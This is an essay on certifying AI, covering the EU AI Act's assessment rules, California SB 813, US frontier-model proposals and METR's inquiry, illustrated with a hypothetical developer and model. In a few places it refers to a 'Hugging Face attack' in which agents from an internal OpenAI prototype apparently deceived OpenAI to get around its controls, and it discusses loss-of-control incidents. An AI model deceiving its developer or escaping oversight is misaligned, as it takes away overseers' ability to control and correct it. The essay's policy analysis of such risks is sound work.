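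The first visit lasted two days, but after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The researchers needed AI agents to help read so much material, and Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that they used a model from the same family as those in the attack.

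The free credits probably gave METR little reason to favour OpenAI, since METR used them to investigate the company. But few non-profits could have paid for them, so a developer could make a similar inquiry much smaller by refusing to provide free credits. METR's need for future invitations is probably a more serious problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time, much as a factory in Gujarat's old system could replace a strict auditor.

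A scheme could remove most of this pressure by setting the terms before anything goes wrong. Developers would contribute money and computing credits to the central fund, and the regulator would decide how much each inquiry needed. Skerry would have a right to specified records, and a third party would settle disputes over what it could publish. Tern could no longer choose its assessor, set the scope or edit the findings.

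### Recognition across borders

Tern might release Petrel in a hundred countries on the same day and would want one certificate to count in all of them. In aviation, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates under the Chicago Convention of 1944 if the issuing country's requirements meet international minimum standards. The United States and the European Union also have an agreement that lets each side validate the other's design approvals with a shorter review.

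Such agreements save much repeated work, but they can spread one authority's mistakes. Indonesia and Ethiopia, where the two airlines were based, had both accepted the 737 MAX, whose design the FAA had certified. After the crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft in detail themselves before allowing it to fly again.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions instead of companies or models. A new international organisation would check whether each country had adopted and was enforcing agreed minimum standards for AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal draws on aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee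 safety and leaves them to supervise their own airlines.

One advantage is that the international organisation wouldn't need access to Petrel's weights, which governments and developers would be reluctant to share. The import ban would be harder to operate. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified model. A country with leading developers might also retaliate instead of complying.

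A certified country could also have good rules and still approve a dangerous product. The inspector general credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record, so the agency would probably have passed an international examination in 2017, the year it certified the 737 MAX. The new organisation would therefore need to recheck a sample of the products national bodies had approved, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's smoke and waste water.

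## Certificates under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts its binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations on AI that regulators in much of the world have issued. The Act requires outside assessment for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk, and the makers of most of the others will assess their own systems. General-purpose models such as Petrel get no certificate.

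### How a system becomes high-risk

Suppose Tern plans two European products that run on Petrel. One ranks job applicants for employers. The other estimates cinema audiences' emotions from video of their faces during trailers.

Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, this applies when the system is either a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate or such a product itself, and the product has to undergo third-party assessment. Software that looks for tumours in hospital scans would usually qualify. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and policing. The list covers both of Tern's new products but probably not its document-sorting service.

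A provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. The provider must record its reasons before release and register the system. Tern couldn't use this exception for the ranking tool because systems that profile people don't qualify.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, give customers adequate information, and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no pass mark like the 95% in S-100, so somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means for a tool that ranks applicants.

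### Who assesses it

*Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, contains most of the rules on who makes that decision.

| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as ranking applicants or scoring credit | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider applies harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
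| Biometric system without full use of such standards | A notified body |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law specifies, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| General-purpose model | Nobody, since the Act has no certification procedure for models |

If a biometric system meant for police forces or immigration authorities needs a notified body, a public market surveillance authority takes that role.

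Tern must itself assess the ranking tool, through a procedure called internal control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, Tern verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. Tern then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

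Nobody outside Tern has to look at the evidence first. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the result is a declaration, not a certificate. The tool still carries the same CE marking as one that a notified body has examined. The only visible difference, which few employers are likely to know about, is that the marking on an examined tool has the notified body's identification number after it.

Self-assessment is the Act's most obvious weakness as a certification scheme. Tern's customers are employers, but the people most likely to suffer from a biased ranking are applicants who never chose the product. Defenders of self-assessment usually reply that authorities can inspect the documentation later and fine Tern, and that Europe doesn't have enough notified bodies to examine every hiring tool. The Commission can also extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law, but it must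 first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

That is a reasonable way to start, but the Commission will need evidence that internal control works, and providers' own files are poor evidence. Authorities could recheck a random sample of self-assessed systems, as was done with pollution audits in Gujarat.

The emotion tool is biometric, so Tern may assess it alone only if Tern fully applies harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. If those standards don't exist, Tern needs a notified body to assess the tool. Either way, Tern would assess the ranking tool without a notified body, though it would have less guidance if the standards didn't exist.

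Providers can normally choose any notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this for many companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Tern would have to apply to the Commission, which would assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and could withdraw the assignment if the body did it badly. This adopts part of the Gujarat reform, since the company no longer picks its assessor, though Tern would still pay the body directly. An unrelated firm that built the same emotion tool on Petrel could still choose its own notified body.

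### What the notified body examines

Suppose the Commission gives the job to Skerry. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, Skerry assesses Tern's quality management system and the technical documentation for the emotion tool. Kuch and Kirmes call the first assessment an audit and the second an inspection, which together make up a product certification.

Skerry can get full access to the data that Tern used for training, validation and testing, where it needs it. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If Tern's tests don't satisfy it, Skerry must run adequate tests itself.

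Skerry can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted "all other reasonable means to verify conformity", found them insufficient and submitted a request with reasons. EU law on trade secrets still applies. The restriction protects Tern from a leak of its most valuable property, but it could also keep Skerry from using the methods that find rare failures. If 3,000 ordinary tests produced no failures, Tern could argue that those tests were sufficient, even though Skerry would want to examine the model to find failures they had missed.

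If the tool passes, Skerry issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which states Skerry's conclusions, any conditions and the data needed to identify the system. If the tool fails, Skerry must give detailed reasons. If it fails because of the training data, Tern must retrain the system before applying again, which is expensive.

*Article 45* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires notified bodies to report refusals, as well as the certificates they issue, to the national authority that oversees them. Providers must declare that they have not submitted the same application to another body. Both rules make it harder for a provider to try one assessor after another until one grants a certificate.

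After issuing the certificate, Skerry carries out periodic audits and may test the tool again. Annex VII doesn't require these audits to be unannounced, even though the EU had made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices after the PIP implant scandal.

*Article 44*, in the European Commission's version, limits a certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. Each renewal requires a reassessment, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. At its current pace, Tern would update Petrel about 88 times in four years, so the number of new assessments would depend on how many of those updates count as substantial modifications.

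### Harmonised standards and the new dates

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", but only with the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy and Tern follows it, authorities presume that Tern's tool meets the Act's accuracy requirement unless they prove otherwise.

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its original 2025 deadline, and the Digital Omnibus still described the standards as delayed in July 2026. The committee's programme includes risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. According to VDE, a German technical association, the forthcoming standard prEN 18285 sets out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. The standard would help two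 notified bodies examine the same system in the same way.

The delay was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and states that the postponement should ensure that standards and other support are ready in time.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
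|---|---|---|
| Rules on notified bodies and duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including both of Tern's products | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

No provider therefore needs a certificate under the Act yet. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Tern could avoid the requirements for a while by releasing the emotion tool in November 2027, but it updates its products so often that it would struggle to keep the exemption.

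Critics can fairly object that applicants will wait another 16 months for protection because a committee was late. But enforcing the original date would have left thousands of providers guessing what "appropriate" accuracy meant. A better compromise might have been to postpone only the requirements that depend on agreed measurements and keep the original date for the others, such as logging and documentation.

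Member states are also late in designating notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming the national authorities that implement the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were slow to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies for medical AI. It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act so far, but these delays suggest the number is small.

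The Omnibus is meant to speed this up. For instance, a body that already assesses medical devices can combine its applications under the medical device law and the AI Act. If authorities have already checked its independence and competence, it may also assess the AI in those devices before it is designated under the AI Act, but it must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

A designation covers only specified kinds of AI, each identified by a code. Skerry would need one code for emotion recognition and another for generative AI, which includes systems that use general-purpose models. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The codes should keep a specialist in fingerprint scanners from certifying Tern's tool, if national authorities test competence carefully.

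### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a self-assessment on the emotion recognition system from RIOT, an art installation that detects a visitor's emotions from webcam images of their face and changes the film accordingly. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it and then tried to improve it enough to pass.

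Autischer and colleagues took their criteria from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six areas, including transparency and data protection. The researchers examined two, reliability and fairness, and left out others partly for lack of time.

The rebuilt system chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but its average confidence was only about 27%, so it gave its chosen emotion barely more probability than the others. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four choices. The earlier documentation had reported accuracy but not this low confidence.

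The researchers also found that the training images were mostly of white people and had no labels for race, sex or age. They added a third set of images, generated demographic labels with another program, and trained a larger model on pictures altered to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

| Measure | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
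| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model passed the 60% minimum for accuracy. It was right for nearly 70% of white faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces, and the researchers judged the gap acceptable. For people aged 70 or over, its accuracy was only 45.6%. The researchers did not fix this because they couldn't find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses.

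An outside assessor would probably have questioned some of this. The two models' accuracy figures come from different collections of images, so part of the improvement may come from the change of test. The study also counts the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but a model with an average confidence of 79% should be right about 79% of the time. This one was right 68% of the time, so it seems to have gone from too little confidence to too much. Whether a 60% pass mark is high enough is also debatable, and the people judging it wanted the system to pass.

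Even so, the exercise exposed a fault that the documentation had hidden and led to a better model, which supports the argument that self-assessment can improve products. It also suggests that a notified body should run some tests of its own even when a provider's documents look satisfactory.

Autischer and colleagues say clearly that their result did not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity, and in January 2026 the harmonised standards were still unfinished. They also did not follow the Act's procedure, which also requires a quality management system, monitoring after release and a formal declaration. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have established conformity either, because it covers an organisation's management. Article 43 requires a notified body to assess an emotion recognition system when there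 are no harmonised standards, so the researchers could not have certified this system themselves if the high-risk rules had already applied.

### General-purpose models

Under the Act, a notified body could certify Tern's emotion tool but not Petrel itself. Developers of general-purpose models have instead had continuing duties since August 2025. Tern must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on Petrel, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

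Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (European Commission, 2025). If Petrel exceeds this threshold, Tern must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Tern doesn't need permission to release Petrel.

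Tern can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluations of these models, with some exceptions. Signing the code does not give Tern a certificate, and it has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard because, according to the Digital Omnibus, a code gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from Tern. If those aren't enough to settle whether Tern complies, the Commission can evaluate Petrel or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then require Tern to reduce a risk, restrict Petrel's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

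A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the AI Office. The panel helps to develop evaluation methods and to judge which models pose systemic risk. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. If the panel learned that Petrel can take over a hospital's network, its alert could lead the office to evaluate Petrel, but the panel could not approve, reject or recall the model.

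This arrangement partly suits general-purpose models. The Act's certificates depend on an intended purpose, which Petrel, unlike an emotion tool, doesn't have. The AI Office can also investigate after any update, without waiting for a certificate to expire. But Tern can release a dangerous model before any outsider has checked it, and the office then has to discover the danger and gather the evidence. For the most capable models, requiring an outside test for specified dangers before release would be safer, even if it led only to a provisional certificate.

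The timing matters even more for models that a developer never sells. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI's internal prototype in the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside these duties.

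## American laws and proposals for frontier models

The United States, like the European Union, has no certificate for frontier models. California will designate auditors, Illinois requires audits, and the federal government tests some models before release if their developers agree. The most ambitious proposals come from developers and their leaders. Two of these would let a government agency or standards body keep a dangerous model off the market.

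### California's SB 813

In 2025, California legislators replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a plan for certifying AI. In the version that Pillsbury, a law firm, described that April, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would set its own requirements and decertify any model that didn't meet them. To win a three-year designation, a body would have to present a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. Under this plan, Skerry could have written S-100 itself, tested Petrel against it and issued the certificate.

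Over the next year and a half, the legislature removed most of this. An analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) describes a January version, sponsored by the organisation Fathom, in which a new state commission would designate "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). By July, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the commission would also write two sets of standards, one covering the minimum that California law requires of an AI system and one describing systems that substantially exceed it. The second set could have become a public pass mark for frontier models.

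Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law does not create a commission or certificates. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must do to become an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants will have to show that they are competent and list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example because it misrepresented its work or let its cybersecurity lapse.

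An earlier draft defined the audits as checks on whether an AI system meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. After a late change, the enacted law defines them as checks on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. The audit therefore examines how Tern manages Petrel rather than Petrel itself. An IVO must still have expertise in assessing a model's risks, but the law sets no level of risk at which a model fails.

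SB 813 is closest to accreditation, since the state recognises auditors and leaves them to judge the models. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding, but they don't have to publish what they found at any particular company.

An independent verification organization (IVO) can accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a model, but the developer can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year. The same freedom to choose a lenient auditor was the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits.

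Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In its announcement, the California State Senate calls the framework voluntary and quotes the law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, who argued that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's deadline.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters gives the deadline for the registry as 1 January 2029, by which time Petrel will have had about 45 more updates at Tern's current pace.

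The new auditors could be most useful for checking compliance with an older law, California's SB 53. Passed in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and an IVO could check whether Tern does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and concludes that California still needs to strengthen how it evaluates and assesses AI.

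### Protection in court

The early versions of SB 813 gave certified developers protection from lawsuits. For example, if criminals used Tern's model Petrel to shut down a hospital while Petrel held a valid certificate from the certifying body Skerry, Tern would have had this protection when the hospital sued it for the damage.

The first version of the bill made the certificate an affirmative defence, so Tern could defeat the claim by proving that Petrel was certified at the time. An amended version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that Tern had taken reasonable care, which the court would accept unless the hospital produced evidence against it. The enacted law has neither provision. Under it, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court would consider Skerry's findings along with the other evidence.

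Changing the defence to a presumption mattered more than changing the presumption to ordinary evidence, because someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove carelessness anyway. But the presumption would still have helped Tern, because the hospital would have had to find fault with Skerry's certificate while Tern held most of the records.

Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certificates without forcing them to, and it lets them know in advance what they must do to avoid liability. Pillsbury thought the bill would reduce regulatory uncertainty. A small developer that couldn't survive one large judgment might value the protection more than Tern would.

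Complete protection from liability would encourage developers to seek the least demanding certification. If Tern's lawyers expect a 2% chance each year of a $500 million judgment over Petrel, that protection is worth about $10 million a year, whether Skerry tests Petrel for six weeks or an afternoon. Tern would therefore have a strong reason to choose the afternoon. The early bill guarded against this to some extent by letting the attorney general decide which bodies could certify, and an amendment added rules on conflicts of interest. But the attorney general would have had to notice that a certifying body was careless, probably before anyone was hurt.

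Legal protection also shifts losses from a certifying body's mistakes onto people who never chose that body. If Skerry wrongly passes Petrel and the hospital can't recover its losses from Tern, the hospital bears them. This would be easier to defend if certificates were strong evidence of safety, but currently even 3,000 tests without a failure provide little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

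Frontier developers do not all support the idea. In its June 2026 legislative framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that compliance with a federal testing regime should not bring immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. California's final rule seems about right for now. Skerry's tests of single messages would be useful evidence of Tern's care if the hospital's attackers got help from single messages, but a court could give the certificate very little weight if they used long conversations that Skerry never tested.

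### Annual audits in Illinois

Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Virginia legislators considered the idea of independent verification organisations in HB 797.

OpenAI wants Congress to build on the Illinois law, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under its proposal, a large developer would hire an independent third party every year to check whether the developer had implemented its own safety framework, internal controls and governance structures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, identifies several weaknesses in this plan. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, and few organisations are qualified to do the audit. The audit would also test compliance with the developer's own framework without checking whether its public reports were complete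 or its redactions were justified.

To address the last problem, Khan proposes filing a confidential, unredacted report with a regulator, who could compare it with the public version and settle disputes. If Tern removed the 88% result from its public report as a trade secret, the regulator would at least see it.

Auditors can reasonably check once a year who has access to Petrel's weights and read that year's change logs. But they would examine most versions of Petrel only after Tern had replaced them, so annual audits would do little to keep a dangerous version from being released.

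These laws are modest in scope partly for political reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Such laws are less likely to make any company do something new, but they can still be useful because they make it harder for a company to abandon a good practice when it becomes expensive.

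### The federal government in 2026

The main federal measure is an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests for advanced hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

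Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public release might be some time later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Thirty days is enough for the three weeks of tests that Skerry ran on Petrel, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial with beginners.

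The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Because the tests are classified, a buyer couldn't use even a good result for Petrel as they would use a certificate.

The order's section on frontier models also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Agencies therefore cannot use this section as their legal basis for a licence, but Congress could still create one. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, which is how commentators sometimes describe it.

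In June the government also used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public after further talks and testing with the Commerce Department.

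Frontier developers already need something like a licence but don't know what they must do to get it. This is one of the better arguments for a formal scheme, and it should appeal to developers as well as people worried about safety. With a published pass mark, Tern would know what to fix, and officials would find it harder to treat Tern and its competitors differently.

In July, Hassabis, who described the June events to Axios as "a bit of a wake-up call", published his plan for an industry-funded standards body resembling FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Three days later, according to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing (also covered in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for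 AI?*, adds that the SEC would oversee the new body, as it does FINRA. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

In October Trump named four officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to run a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority.

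The White House AI task force is supposed to implement an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write a standard and test models against it, but without a new law it could probably enforce the results only if its members agreed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can be effective but that the government and other major stakeholders need to be involved.

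### Three proposals for testing before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should have to go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. OpenAI had published its own plan about a week earlier, and Hassabis followed with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July.

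Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three want the United States to set the terms and want rules only for the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree most about who should make the final decision. OpenAI would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models.

| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI |
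|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then a qualified outside evaluator; a government agency could take over the second role | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories for security matters | CAISI before release; assessors certified by CAISI at regular intervals |
| What they test | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen these | Cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities; deception and attempts to get around safeguards | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, and progress towards AI that improves itself |
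| Who pays | Left open; the options include government money and a shared industry fund | Mostly the industry | Congress for CAISI; developers for their annual audits |
| When it binds | Outside evaluation starts within six months of a law's enactment | Voluntary at first, then compulsory once the tests prove effective and robust | Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity |
| Who can stop a release | A government agency or a court, in defined circumstances | The standards body, by failing the model in the compulsory stage | Nobody |

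The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal comes closest of the three to combining certification with a licence. A body separate from the developer would test each frontier model against a set protocol, and a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The rule would cover foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download.

Anthropic's framework is weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft can't enter service until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless an agency identified one of four violations:

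- The developer's reports or the outside evaluation are missing.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer or ban it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. The agency could restrict a model already in use, but only in extreme cases.

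Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency. One would make it go to court for every remedy, and another would forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, if Skerry wrongly concluded that Petrel was safe, an agency that knew about the mistake could act only by showing that Skerry was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. That would be a poor way to deal with a model that can break into hospitals. But Anthropic had good reason to worry about arbitrary decisions, and its own models were frozen that same month. Fast court review of the agency's judgement would protect developers while still letting the agency use what it knows.

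The framework also leaves a gap in which developers it covers. It applies only to those that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If Tern earned $400 million and spent $900 million, it would be exempt, even though Petrel had crossed its cyber threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make sense.

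### Objections to self-regulation

Hassabis's plan quickly won support from the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed it, according to Kahn, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation.

Critics doubted that an industry body would be strict. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told CIO magazine that "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest.

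Hassabis described to Axios a board with a majority of independent members, and he has suggested that the body eventually write secret tests without the developers. Both measures would help make the body more independent, but it would still rely on a few developers for money.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical argument for starting with voluntary tests but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. The lack of such a roadmap seems to be the most important gap in the plan. Hassabis would make the tests mandatory once they are shown to be effective and robust, but does not explain who would decide that, or by when. Tests of frontier models will always have faults, so a developer that disliked the tests could keep finding reasons to wait. A law could set a date for mandatory testing and require the body to publicly justify any delay.

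### A deadline without a veto

OpenAI's plan has the opposite problem. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could only recommend changes. If Tern released Petrel with filters that CAISI had broken, Tern's only immediate duty would be to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Tern might later be liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

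CAISI would also have a deadline. If it didn't finish in time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose five developers each submit a model every month, and one team needs three weeks for an evaluation. Two teams could evaluate about 35 of the year's 60 models, and the other 25 could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan considers this the plan's central weakness, because the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. A limited extension would be a better default than automatic permission.

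CAISI already has trouble keeping leaders. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people from frontier developers, since hardly anyone else has the expertise. CAISI needs conflict-of-interest rules, but it can't do its job if it excludes everyone who has worked for a developer.

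OpenAI opposes giving CAISI a veto because, it argues, a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim. The argument is convincing for ordinary risks, where customers and courts can correct mistakes after release, but much less convincing for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

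The plan resembles certification in one effect, in that federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. But the rule as worded requires only an evaluation, so Petrel could do badly and still qualify.

OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws that regulate the same risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing the most advanced systems requires expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. That is probably true of classified tests. But Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. SB 53 is already in force, and cancelling it before those methods are ready could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Anthropic wants Congress not to override state laws unless the federal rules are at least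 as strong as its own proposals.

Both companies' plans would need certified or licensed assessors, who mostly don't exist yet. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest, since there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many products for an agency to handle. Petrel and its competitors may eventually have that many versions, but a government team could start with the most dangerous ones.

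### What counts as an incident

Small differences in wording could decide which failures the government hears about. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident". Anthropic's framework counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack could well be a loss of control under the bill. Nobody was reported hurt, so under Anthropic's definition it would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the agents having deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

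Anthropic's definition is too narrow because it excludes escapes that injure nobody, and regulators need those warnings. The bill's wording is also a problem, because it might cover every agent that ignores an instruction. Khan expects a long argument over such terms. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

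The plans also differ on models that developers keep internal. Hassabis's 30-day review would not have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to include any internal model substantially riskier than those they sell. OpenAI's certified assessors would also examine highly capable internal models. If an assessor found such a model dangerous, someone would need the power to halt its use inside the company, because blocking its release would not stop that use. Anthropic's framework comes closest to providing that power, because its power to restrict deployed models in extreme cases could extend to internal use.

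## How certificates are updated, suspended and withdrawn

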